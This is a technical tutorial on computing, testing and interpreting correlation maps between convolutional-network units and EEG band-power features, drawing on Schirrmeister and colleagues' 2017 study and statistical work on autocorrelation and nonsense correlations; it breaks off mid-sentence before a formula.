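# Correlation maps between network units and input features in convolutional networks: how to compute, check and read them

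## What a correlation map relates: units, layers and input features

A correlation map shows how closely the outputs of each layer in a trained neural network follow known features of the input. An analyst picks a feature that can be measured without the network, such as the strength of a 10 Hz rhythm in a brain recording, and correlates it with each layer's outputs. The map can only show features that someone thought to compute beforehand.

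Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, where they called it an "input-feature unit-output correlation map". Their networks decoded movement from electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The networks took in nearly raw voltages, and nobody specified which properties of the signal they should extract, so the researchers needed a way to find out afterwards which ones the networks had extracted.

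### Filters, units and receptive fields

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. For example, in a recording from one electrode with 250 numbers per second, a convolution with ten weights multiplies each of the first ten numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the products to produce a single value. It then moves one step along and repeats this. Each output value is a unit, although some papers use "unit" for the whole set of outputs from one filter. A filter consists of all the units that share a set of weights, and a layer usually has dozens of filters. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the network's final outputs match the labels of the training examples.

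Two other operations come between the convolutions. A nonlinear function changes each value separately; without it, several convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one larger convolution. Schirrmeister and colleagues mostly used ELU, which leaves a positive value unchanged and turns a negative value $x$ into $e^x - 1$, so large negative inputs give outputs near −1. Pooling then reduces the number of outputs. Max-pooling over three neighbours keeps only the largest value, which leaves a third as many units.

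The receptive field of a unit is the stretch of input that can affect it. In the first convolution this is just the ten samples under the weights. A unit in the second convolution combines ten outputs of the first block, each of which already depends on several samples, so its receptive field is longer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the size after $L$ layers as

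$$R = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the number of neighbouring values that layer $l$ combines and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of steps it moves between one output and the next. Suppose a network alternates convolutions of length 10 (stride 1) with max-pooling of length 3 (stride 3). The first convolution adds 9 to the initial 1 and the first pooling adds 2, for a receptive field of 12 samples. Neighbouring units now lie three samples apart. The second convolution therefore adds 9 × 3 = 27 and the second pooling 2 × 3 = 6, which makes 45. After that the spacing is nine samples, and so on. Most of the growth with depth comes from the strides, which multiply.

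The formula gives the largest region of the input that can affect a unit. In networks for visual tasks, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence on a unit follows a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Samples near the edges hardly affect the unit. A feature averaged evenly over the whole receptive field, as in the 2017 map, therefore only approximates the input that affects the unit.

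### Brain rhythms and band power

An EEG electrode records the summed potentials that arise where neurons receive their inputs. According to *Cortical Oscillations during Gait*, a rhythm in a given frequency range arises when many neurons fluctuate together, so its strength reflects their synchrony and is a poor measure of how active they are. Researchers divide the frequencies into bands, whose limits vary slightly between studies. Schirrmeister and colleagues looked mainly at alpha (7–13 Hz), beta (13–31 Hz) and a high part of the gamma range (71–91 Hz).

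Moving a hand changes alpha, beta and gamma activity. In magnetic recordings, *Cortical theta–gamma coupling governs the adaptive control of motor commands* reports that alpha and beta fell from about 250 milliseconds before the start of a movement to 250 milliseconds after it, while gamma rose briefly within 100 milliseconds of the start. The responses were clearest near the sensorimotor strip, the band of cortex that handles movement and touch, on the side opposite the moving hand. In *Dichotomous frequency-dependent phase synchrony in the sensorimotor network characterizes simplistic movement*, Buch, Brandon and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern using electrodes inside the skulls of seven epilepsy patients, with less activity at 3–33 Hz and more at 70–100 Hz.

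It is less clear why alpha falls when a region becomes active. The alpha-range rhythm over the motor areas is called mu, and *Cortical processing during robot and functional electrical stimulation* notes that neurons fire faster during sensorimotor tasks while mu weakens. The traditional explanation is that a resting area idles in synchrony and that activity breaks up the synchrony. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Characterizing Brain–Body Interactions during Movement* describes this idling theory as increasingly contested, partly because alpha sometimes rises with the demands of a task. The rise in gamma is easier to explain because it accompanies the faster firing.

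A decoder only needs the changes to happen in different places for different movements, whatever causes them. The bands differ in how localized their changes are. *Human Motor Cortical Activity Is Selectively Phase-Entrained on Underlying Rhythms* used electrodes placed directly on the cortex of 14 people and found that beta fell over a wide area, while high-frequency activity rose only at sites belonging to the finger that moved. *Differential Beta and Gamma Activity Modulation during Unimanual and Bimanual Motor Learning* found that when subjects used one hand, beta fell on both sides of the brain but gamma rose mainly on the side opposite that hand.

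The input feature in the correlation map is band power. To compute it, the analyst filters the signal to one frequency band, takes the envelope (the slowly changing height of the oscillation), squares it and averages it over a unit's receptive field. If an alpha oscillation shrinks from 10 microvolts to 5, its squared envelope drops from 100 to 25 square microvolts. A map built on average voltage would miss this change, because the voltage averages to zero over whole cycles in both cases.

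### Pearson correlation

Schirrmeister and colleagues specify "linear correlations" between band power and unit outputs. The standard measure of linear correlation is Pearson's coefficient. For $n$ pairs of values $x_i$ and $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. Say that alpha power in five successive receptive fields is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that the five corresponding units of one filter put out 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both means are 3. The deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for power and −1, −2, 1, 0, 2 for the outputs. Their products add up to 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8, each set of squared deviations adds up to 10, and $r = 8/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.8$.

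Multiplying all the outputs by 100 would leave $r$ at 0.8, so correlations can be compared across filters with very different output ranges. Flipping the sign of the outputs would give −0.8, which indicates tracking just as well because the next layer can undo the flip with a negative weight. The 2017 scalp maps therefore average absolute values.

A low $r$ rules out only a straight-line relation. If the outputs were 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, $r$ would be 0 even though alpha power would determine them exactly, since each output is the squared distance of alpha power from 3.

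### The 2017 study

The correlation maps in the study come from the High-Gamma Dataset, which was recorded in a laboratory equipped to detect high frequencies. MOABB, a public collection of EEG datasets, lists 14 subjects, 128 electrodes and an average of 963 four-second trials per subject. An arrow on a screen showed the subject whether to tap the fingers of the left hand, tap those of the right hand, clench the toes, or rest. The last two runs of each session, about 160 trials, were used as the test set.

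*Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the paper, gives 20 subjects instead, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with 14. It also reports that the researchers resampled the recordings to 250 Hz and decoded from the 44 electrodes over the motor cortex, because using all the electrodes lowered accuracy. For the maps, they returned to the full set to cover the whole scalp.

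Their deep network has four blocks and a final classification layer. The first block splits its convolution into one part that runs along time and another that combines all the electrodes, with a separate weight for each pairing of an electrode and a temporal filter. The remaining blocks convolve only along time. The layer sizes in the table are the defaults in Braindecode, the library in which they released their code. The other columns are calculated from these sizes for an input of 522 samples, the shortest that yields a prediction.

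| Stage | Filters | Units per filter | Receptive field (samples) | Duration at 250 Hz | Cycles of a 10 Hz rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 25 | 171 | 12 | 48 ms | 0.5 |
| Block 2 | 50 | 54 | 45 | 180 ms | 1.8 |
| Block 3 | 100 | 15 | 144 | 576 ms | 5.8 |
| Block 4 | 200 | 2 | 441 | 1.76 s | 17.6 |
| Output | 4 (one per class) | 1 | 522 | 2.09 s | 20.9 |

The values in the last column limit what a map could show. A unit in block 1 covers half an alpha cycle, which is too little to distinguish a strong rhythm from a weak one near its peak. An 80 Hz gamma cycle lasts 12.5 milliseconds, so nearly four fit in the same window. The architecture therefore allows units in the first block to estimate gamma power, but a good estimate of alpha power is possible only in later blocks.

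The baseline was filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP), a standard method that explicitly uses band power. It filters the EEG into frequency bands, finds weighted sums of electrode signals whose power differs between classes, and passes the logarithm of that power to a classifier. Averaged over the High-Gamma Dataset and a second dataset of nine people imagining movements, accuracy was 84.0% for the deep network and 82.1% for FBCSP, compared with 25% for guessing among four classes. The difference was statistically significant, but when frequencies below 4 Hz were removed, it shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer significant.

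Two decoders can have similar accuracy but rely on different features. On the High-Gamma Dataset, the deep network confused feet with rest in 26 trials, compared with 42 for FBCSP, but it confused the right hand with rest in 21 trials, compared with 12 for FBCSP. Schirrmeister and colleagues took such differences as hints that their network had found different features, though only two of the differences between the two error tables were significant.

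They gave three reasons for inspecting the network. First, they wanted to verify that it was using brain signals. Eye movements also produce voltages at the scalp, so if a subject's eyes drifted in the direction of the arrow, a network could tell left-hand from right-hand trials without decoding any hand movement. Second, they wanted to know which EEG features drove its decisions. Third, they hoped that such networks might eventually be used for brain mapping, which means locating the activity that distinguishes one movement from another.

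Band power was the natural feature to start with, because decades of research on movement had established where it should change. The study also included a shallow network, modelled on FBCSP, that squares its filtered signals, averages them over 75 samples and takes the logarithm. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), which applies the same design to decoding speech from EEG, calls it "an explicit band-power estimator". Finding band power in the shallow network would therefore be expected. It was an open question whether the deep network would also show it, because that network has no squaring step and pools over three samples at a time. If its units follow band power, they do so through some combination of steps that nobody designed to compute it.

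### Carried, learned and used

"The network tracks alpha power" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a layer carries information about the feature, meaning that the feature can be estimated better with the layer's outputs than without them. A reliable correlation between band power and unit outputs supports this directly, as does a successful reconstruction of band power from the layer's outputs. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) used linear regression to reconstruct band power from the convolutional layers of EEG networks. At C3, an electrode over the left motor area, the fit accounted for around 80% of the variance at 10–12 Hz but less than 60% at 8–10 Hz. A layer can carry information about a feature without computing it. For example, alpha and beta power fall together during movement, so a filter that responds only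 to beta will also correlate with alpha.

A second claim is that the network learned this information through training. Even random weights preserve much of the input. When a rhythm's amplitude increases, a random convolution will usually produce larger swings in its output, and max-pooling turns these into larger values, so an untrained network can show sizeable correlations with band power. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore count a correlation as learned only where it differs systematically from that in an untrained network of the same design.

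The third claim, that the network uses the feature, is about its predictions. A layer may carry alpha power that no later layer uses, in which case changing the alpha power of the input would not change the decision. Correlations inside the network cannot rule this out, so the 2017 study added the perturbation map, which alters the strength of rhythms in the input and relates the alterations to changes in the network's outputs. Even if the network uses the feature, the layer that carries it may not have learned anything. If the first block kept its random weights and only the later blocks were trained, the later blocks could still base their decisions on whatever alpha power the first block passed on.

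## Computing a correlation map and its chance level

To compute a correlation map, an analyst needs a trained network, a set of recorded trials and a list of frequency bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe the computation in words. Written out for one layer, it has seven steps:

1. Band-pass filter the recording. For each electrode $e$ and band $b$, keep only the frequencies in the band. Call the result $x_{e,b}(t)$.
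2. Take the envelope and square it. The usual tool is the Hilbert transform $\mathcal{H}$, which delays every frequency by a quarter of a cycle. The squared envelope is $P_{e,b}(t) = x_{e,b}(t)^2 + \mathcal{H}[x_{e,b}](t)^2$. For a steady wave of amplitude $A$, the two terms are $A^2\cos^2$ and $A^2\sin^2$ of the same angle, so they add up to $A^2$ at every moment.
3. Average over the receptive field. If neighbouring units lie $S$ samples apart and each has a receptive field of $R$ samples, unit $j$ (counting from 0) gets the feature value $F_{e,b}(j) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} P_{e,b}(jS+k)$.
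4. Run the network on the unfiltered recording and store the outputs $h_f(j)$ of every filter $f$.
5. Join all trials end to end and compute Pearson's $r_{f,e,b}$ between $F_{e,b}$ and $h_f$.
6. Average the absolute values over the layer's $K$ filters: $M_{e,b} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{f=1}^{K} |r_{f,e,b}|$.
7. Draw one scalp map per band and layer, colouring each electrode by $M_{e,b}$. The published maps also subtract the values for an untrained network and average the differences over subjects.

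In block 2 of the deep network, for example, units lie nine samples apart and have receptive fields of 45 samples. The first unit gets the mean of $P$ over samples 1 to 45, and the second gets the mean over samples 10 to 54. Squaring has to come before averaging. If the envelope is 0 microvolts for half the window and 10 for the other half, the mean of the squares is 50, but the square of the mean is 25.

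With 128 electrodes, three bands and 375 filters across the four blocks, each subject has 144,000 correlations. Step 6 reduces these to 1,536 values on 12 scalp maps.

Readers can judge a correlation map only if they know how each of these steps was done. In *A medium-weight deep convolutional neural network-based approach for onset epileptic seizures classification*, Nemati and Meshgini (2022) computed correlation maps for a network that detects epileptic seizures. They describe averaging the amplitudes of each band over a receptive field and comparing them with the layer's output. But they don't specify whether they squared the amplitudes, how they combined the filters or what baseline they used, so nobody could reproduce their map from the description.

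### Matching the window to the receptive field

Suppose a unit outputs exactly the mean power over its own $R$ samples, but the analyst averages over a different number of samples. If the power at each sample were independent of the power at the others, and one window lay inside the other, the correlation would drop from 1 to

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{shorter window}}{\text{longer window}}}$$

Using block 4's window of 441 samples for every layer would lower the correlations in earlier layers. If neighbouring samples of band power were independent, units that perfectly tracked power in their own layer's window would score 0.16 in block 1, 0.32 in block 2, 0.57 in block 3 and 1 in block 4. The network would appear to build up a representation of band power gradually, although every layer already had a perfect one. Real band power changes slowly, so neighbouring samples are similar and the correlations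 would drop by less.

A window of the right length can still be misaligned with the receptive field. Under the same assumption, a shift of $d$ samples reduces a perfect correlation to $1 - d/R$. Many moving-average routines centre the window on the current sample. If the analyst pairs such an average with a receptive field that begins at that sample, the shift is half a window and the correlation falls to 0.5.

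In the first layers, even with a correctly placed window, the alpha power assigned to a unit depends partly on voltages outside its receptive field. The alpha band used in the study is 6 Hz wide (7–13 Hz), so its envelope cannot change much within a sixth of a second (about 170 milliseconds). The receptive field of a unit in block 1 lasts only 48 milliseconds.

### What a linear correlation misses

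A filter can respond strongly to a rhythm even when its output is uncorrelated with the rhythm's power. For example, if an alpha wave has an amplitude of 5 microvolts in one cycle and 10 in the next, its power is 25 and then 100. A filter that copies the wave, sampled at four points per cycle, outputs 5, 0, −5, 0 and then 10, 0, −10, 0. The output averages zero over each cycle, so its correlation with power, $r$, is exactly 0.

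After the convolution, ELU squeezes the negative values to about −1, which raises $r$ to 0.17. Taking the maximum over each whole cycle then leaves 5 and 10, which rise with the power. Whether max-pooling covers a whole cycle depends on the frequency. At 250 samples per second, a cycle at 80 Hz lasts about three samples, the same as the pooling length in the deep network, while a cycle at 10 Hz lasts 25. The output of a unit in block 1 can therefore approximate gamma power, but it still rises and falls with each alpha cycle.

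An early layer can retain alpha power even if its alpha map is nearly blank. If one filter outputs $A\cos\theta$ and another outputs $A\sin\theta$, neither correlates with $A^2$ when all phases occur equally often. But the sum of their squares is $A^2$, which later layers can approximate.

An analyst who suspects such filters can correlate their outputs with the band-passed voltage. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest extending their maps to phase and to the raw voltage, which would also reveal filters that respond to brief voltage deflections after a cue. Phase is circular, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same phase but very different numbers. Correlating the outputs with the sine and cosine of the phase avoids this problem.

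### Choices that change the map

The analyst first chooses which features to test. Schirrmeister and colleagues computed correlations for the three bands they expected to matter and for a bank of bands from 0 to 119 Hz. For one subject, at an electrode over the right motor area, the correlations peaked in the alpha and beta bands, with a weaker peak around 75 Hz. Testing such a bank takes little extra computing time and lets the analyst see whether the expected bands stand out. It is the safer starting point for tasks whose physiology is less well understood.

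The correlation also depends on the scale of the feature. The logarithm of power, which FBCSP uses, turns equal ratios into equal steps. If power doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 while a filter outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, $r$ is 0.93 for power and 1 for log power. Raw power suits the 2017 question of whether a filter approximates the mean squared envelope. Log power is better for finding any steady response to a rhythm's strength, and it is less affected by large bursts.

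Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) replaces every value by its position in the order from smallest to largest. Suppose that power in five windows is 1, 2, 1, 2 and 100, and the outputs are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10. The first four pairs have a correlation of zero. The fifth, which might come from a muscle twitch that disturbed both the electrode and the network, raises Pearson's $r$ to 0.99 but the rank correlation only to 0.56. Pearson's coefficient has the advantage of measuring how closely a feature follows the outputs in a straight line. The next layer can use such a feature directly, because its convolution forms weighted sums of the outputs. Computing both coefficients takes little computation, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the scatter plot.

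Without the absolute values in step 6, two filters with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 would average to zero. In the single-subject example from 2017, the alpha and beta bands showed large correlations of both signs. However, discarding the signs means that the map cannot fall to zero, and a few strong correlations can be hidden when averaged with many weak ones.

The analyst also has to choose between training trials and held-out trials. On training trials, a unit in a late layer may output a high value for every right-hand trial because the network has memorized those trials. Since alpha power also differs between the movements, the unit will correlate with alpha power more strongly than it would on new trials. Held-out trials avoid this problem, but there are usually fewer of them, which makes chance correlations larger. The High-Gamma Dataset, for example, has about 880 training trials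 and 160 test trials per subject.

Finally, joining all trials end to end mixes two kinds of variation. Power rises and falls within a trial, and its average also differs from one trial to the next. The two can even point in opposite directions:

| | Power | Outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Trial 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| Both joined | | | 0.95 |

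Schirrmeister and colleagues acknowledge that their maps combine variation within trials and variation between trials, and note that the method could easily separate them. The analyst can isolate the variation within trials by subtracting each trial's mean from its power values and its outputs before correlating, and the variation between trials by correlating the trial means. A correlation within trials is better evidence that a unit follows power from moment to moment. A correlation between trials could also arise because both quantities depend on the movement class or drifted during the session, for instance as an electrode slowly lost contact with the scalp.

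The separation is harder for deep layers. The networks decoded about 4.5 seconds (1,125 samples) per trial, and block 4's window covers 441 samples. The windows within a trial overlap so much that little variation remains.

### The expected value when nothing is related

If a filter's outputs had no relation to band power, $r$ would average zero over many repeats of the experiment, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent pairs of values. The absolute value does not average zero. For a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

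$$E|r| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 independent pairs, the chance level is 0.08. Averaging over 200 filters or 14 subjects makes a chance map smoother, but its values still approach 0.08.

Subtracting this floor overcorrects wherever a real correlation exists. For $n = 100$, a true correlation of 0.3 gives an expected absolute value of 0.30, because the estimate hardly ever changes sign, and subtracting the floor of 0.08 would leave 0.22. A true correlation of 0.1 gives 0.117 and would shrink to 0.04. Correcting the squares works better because, for weak correlations, the expected value of $r^2$ is close to the true square plus $1/n$. The analyst can average the squares over filters, subtract $1/n$ and take the square root. Subtracting an untrained network's map removes the floor only if the trained and untrained outputs have the same effective sample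 size.

### Effective sample size

The formula needs the number of independent pairs, and successive values of band power are far from independent. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review corrections for this. For two unrelated series of $N$ samples with autocorrelations $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ at a lag of $k$ samples, the effective sample size is

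$$n = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

The simplest case, which Bartlett worked out in 1935, is a series in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. With fractions $a$ and $b$ for the two series, the autocorrelations are $a^k$ and $b^k$. The sum is then a geometric series, and the formula becomes

$$n = N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

For 1,000 samples with $a = b = 0.99$, the product $ab$ is 0.9801 and $n$ is about 10. The expected absolute correlation between two unrelated series is then 0.25, compared with 0.025 for 1,000 independent pairs. The threshold for significance also rises. *Assessing time series correlation significance* gives the standard rule that, for independent data, $\sqrt{n-3}\,\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the 5% level, the absolute correlation must exceed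 0.06 with 1,000 independent pairs and 0.63 with 10.

Both series have to be slow for this to happen. If $b$ is 0, $n$ equals $N$ however slow the other series is.

Step 3 deliberately makes the feature vary slowly. Averaging even independent values over a window of 100 samples produces an autocorrelation of 0.99 at a lag of one sample. If the unit outputs are equally smooth, the effective sample size is roughly $3N/2R$, so the chance level depends on the layer. The table applies this to the 160 test trials of one subject, with a small correction because windows cannot cross from one trial into the next.

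| Layer | Window (samples) | Effective sample size | Expected absolute correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12 | 22,000 | 0.005 |
| Block 2 | 45 | 5,800 | 0.010 |
| Block 3 | 144 | 1,700 | 0.019 |
| Block 4 | 441 | 440 | 0.038 |

The chance level rises sevenfold from the first block to the last, even though no unit in this calculation tracks any input feature. An increase in correlation with depth therefore counts as a finding only after comparison with a separate chance level for each layer.

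Actual floors will be higher than in the table, which assumes that power fluctuates independently before the averaging. *Dynamics of Long-Range Temporal Correlations in Broadband EEG* cites evidence that the autocorrelations of theta (roughly 4–7 Hz), alpha and beta envelopes decay only as a power of the lag. If the autocorrelations of both series decayed as $k^{-0.4}$, the sum in the formula would keep growing with the length of the recording, and doubling the recording would less than double $n$. Bartlett's version uses only the autocorrelations at a lag of one sample, so it would not account for this slow decay.

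The whole sum is hard to estimate because autocorrelations at long lags are mostly noise. Some of the methods that Afyouni and colleagues compare ignore all lags beyond a fifth of the recording. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses every lag, but the estimated variance of $r$ can then be negative. In that case the method uses $1/n$ instead, where $n$ is the full number of samples, so it doesn't correct for autocorrelation.

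Overlapping inputs inflate the apparent sample size in the same way. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained their networks on 625 overlapping crops per trial, or about 550,000 per subject, and they note that these crops are highly correlated. If a test treated every crop as independent, a correlation of 0.003 would be significant. Using the 880 trials as the sample size raises the threshold to 0.07.

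### Nonsense correlations in neuroscience

The statistician Udny Yule called such accidental relations between slow series "nonsense correlations" in 1926. His example was the mortality rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and a behavioural variable generated independently of them. The standard significance test for linear regression found a relation in all 1,000 simulations.

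The same error occurs with real recordings. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the firing of 40,010 mouse neurons with Bitcoin's price during the recording. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price, but 4.9% did when Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, which have no slow trend. Filtering the slow trends out of the price greatly reduced the number of correlated neurons.

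Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that the problem could affect an established finding. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent the reward an animal expects from each available action. When they simulated neurons that did represent expected reward, the usual analysis detected 42% of them. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons whose firing rate wandered at random as representing expected reward. When they paired recordings from a monkey's motor cortex with expected rewards from an unrelated simulated task, the analysis classified 36% of the neurons this way.

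Lengthening the experiment by doubling the number of blocks left the error rate unchanged. For a pure random walk, the rate should even rise with the number of trials, because the test's threshold falls as samples accumulate while the slow drift continues.

Held-out data does not protect against the problem either. Harris tested several remedies on the simulated neurons, with a behavioural variable that either switched between two values in blocks or drifted continuously. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method found a relation that did not exist.

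| Method | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, runs of successive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation fails because a drift that spans the session links the held-out trials to the trials around them. Harris also found too many false positives after removing the predictable part of each series, and after randomizing the phases of its frequency components. The linear shift method keeps a central stretch of one series fixed, slides the other past it and checks whether the original alignment gives the strongest relation. This preserves the slow drifts in both series. The method's guarantee requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning it shows no consistent trend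 from the beginning to the end of sessions.

### Shuffling trials

The most direct way to estimate the chance level of a correlation map is to shuffle band power across trials while leaving the data within each trial intact. The analyst keeps each trial's outputs in place, gives each trial the band power of another trial drawn at random without repeats, and recomputes the map through step 6. The average of 999 shuffled maps estimates the chance level for each electrode, band and layer. If $c$ of the shuffled values equal or exceed the real value, the p-value is $(c+1)/1000$.

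The shuffle has to keep whole trials together. When Meijer shuffled single time points instead, 41.5% of the neurons still tested as correlated with the Bitcoin price, because the shuffled price no longer had its slow trend. The rate fell to 5.6% with price series from other dates, which do have such trends, and to 4.2% with the linear shift.

Shuffling trials preserves any time course the trials share. In most trials, for example, alpha power falls soon after the arrow appears. A unit that follows alpha power will therefore still correlate with the alpha power of other trials, which raises the chance level that the correlation for correctly paired trials has to exceed.

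Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired neurons with expected rewards from other sessions. In one set of recordings, this comparison cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* that the comparison might miss real signals. Their own sessions had similar block structures, so expected rewards in one session resembled those in another. Even so, several brain areas in their recordings, including the striatum, stayed above chance under this strict test.

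An analyst can use the same property deliberately by shuffling only among trials of the same class, which keeps both the shared time course and the average difference between classes. If a correlation exceeds this stricter baseline, the unit follows fluctuations in power that the class label does not explain.

Trial shuffling also assumes that the trials are interchangeable, which is false if the signals drift over the session. If power and outputs both decline from the first trial to the last, shuffling removes the decline, so the real pairing can correlate more strongly than the shuffled ones because of the drift alone. A linear shift by whole trials avoids this. With 160 test trials, the analyst can keep the outputs of the middle 122 fixed and slide the power series by up to 19 trials in either direction. Under Harris's conservative rule, the result is significant at the 5% level if the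 unshifted pairing gives a stronger correlation than every shifted one.

### Testing across subjects

Different people's recordings are independent, however slow the signals are within a session. Harris therefore defines a correlation between time series as a relation that holds across repeats of the experiment. In the 2017 study, each subject has a separately trained network, so the analyst can reduce each subject's data to one number per electrode, band and layer, and then test the 14 subjects' numbers for each combination.

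Every subject's mean absolute correlation is above zero even in pure noise, so testing whether the 14 subjects' means tend to be positive will return the smallest p-value the test can produce. Using signed correlations does not easily solve this, because the networks learn their filters separately and filter 7 in one has no counterpart in another. The analyst has to subtract each subject's own chance level, computed from shuffled trials, before testing the differences.

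A sign-flipping test suits these differences because, if they were due only to chance and symmetric around zero, each would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With 14 subjects, there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16,384, or about 0.00012.

Pairing one subject's outputs with another subject's band power is also a good check on the whole procedure. Afyouni and colleagues did this with brain scans, correlating a signal from one person with signals from 114 brain regions of another. They found 35% of the regions significant with the uncorrected test and 2.6% with their corrected version. If many more than 5% of such mismatched pairs come out significant in a correlation map pipeline, something in its test is wrong.

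### Many bands and electrodes

Each set of maps has 1,536 values, so testing each value at the 5% level produces about 77 false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00003. This is below the smallest p-value possible with 14 subjects, so no electrode could pass, however strong the effect.

A test based on the largest value in the map avoids this problem. For each pattern of signs, the analyst flips all of a subject's maps together, averages over subjects and records the largest value across all maps. An electrode is significant if its real value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity, and flipping their values together preserves this correlation, so the test does not correct for 1,536 tests as if they were independent. The values need rescaling first, for example by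 dividing each by its standard error over subjects. Otherwise most of the maxima would come from the noisier deep layers, which would set the threshold for all layers.

Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, is less strict. Schirrmeister and colleagues did this for their comparisons of decoding accuracy. Neither kind of correction helps if the test for each electrode is faulty. In Meijer's data, about 35% of the neurons still correlated significantly with the Bitcoin price after a Bonferroni correction, because the original p-values were far too small. When Meijer computed the p-values using price series from other dates, only 0.07% of the neurons remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate.

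EEG researchers often use a cluster-based permutation test. *Temporal integration as "common currency" of brain and self* combined this test with rank correlations at each electrode. The analyst marks all electrodes whose values exceed a preset threshold, groups adjacent ones into clusters, adds up the values in each cluster, and compares these sums with the largest sum from each permutation. The test is therefore more sensitive to broad, moderate effects, such as the fall in beta power over both sides of the head, than to a gamma effect confined to one or two electrodes. A significant result applies to the cluster as a whole, so it doesn't show exactly where the effect ends.

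## Comparing the trained network with an untrained one

A correlation can be well above its chance level without being a result of training. To find out what training contributed, the analyst computes the same map for an untrained network and compares the two maps.

### How random filters pick up band power

A sine wave that passes through a convolution remains a sine wave of the same frequency. Its timing and amplitude change, and the factor by which the amplitude changes (the gain) depends on the frequency. At 250 samples per second, a filter with weights 1 and −1 has a gain of 0.25 at 10 Hz and 1.69 at 80 Hz. With weights 1 and 1, the gains are 1.98 and 1.07. Random weights favour no frequency on average, but each filter passes some frequencies more strongly than others.

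After the convolution, the wave still averages zero, however strong the rhythm is. The nonlinear function changes this. The simplest one is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the wave has amplitude $B$, ReLU keeps only the positive half of each cycle, and the average over a whole cycle is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\pi} B\sin\theta\,d\theta = \frac{B}{\pi}$$

Pooling that averages over whole cycles turns an amplitude of 5 into 1.6 and an amplitude of 10 into 3.2, without any learning. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe the same effect in a version of their shallow network that uses ELU instead of squaring. The average still grows with the amplitude, but less steeply than with squaring.

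With ELU, the effect depends on the signal's scale, because the function is almost linear near zero. A wave of amplitude 0.1 averages 0.0012 after ELU, about 1% of its amplitude, while a wave of amplitude 1 averages 0.096, about 10%. If the weights are small, the outputs mostly follow the wave and hardly reflect its strength.

Max-pooling works at any scale, because the largest of several values grows with the amplitude even when all of them are tiny. But the pooling has to cover enough of a cycle. Suppose a random filter in block 1 of the deep network passes a single rhythm whose amplitude is 1 half of the time and 2 the other half, at all phases equally often. Leaving ELU aside, the maximum of three neighbouring samples behaves as follows:

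| | 80 Hz rhythm | 10 Hz rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum, relative to the amplitude | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Range, relative to the amplitude | 0.43 to 1 | −0.97 to 1 |
| Correlation with power | 0.86 | 0.07 |

Real EEG mixes all frequencies and is much stronger at the slow ones, so the gamma correlation in a real untrained network would be far lower than 0.86. The example still shows why a single baseline value for the whole network is not enough, since the baseline varies with the band and the layer. By block 3, neighbouring outputs are nine samples apart before pooling, so three of them span about one alpha cycle, and random weights can start to pass on alpha power too.

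### The 2017 subtraction

The 2017 maps show the average absolute correlation in the trained network minus that in the untrained one. For electrode $e$, band $b$ and a layer with $K$ filters, the published value is

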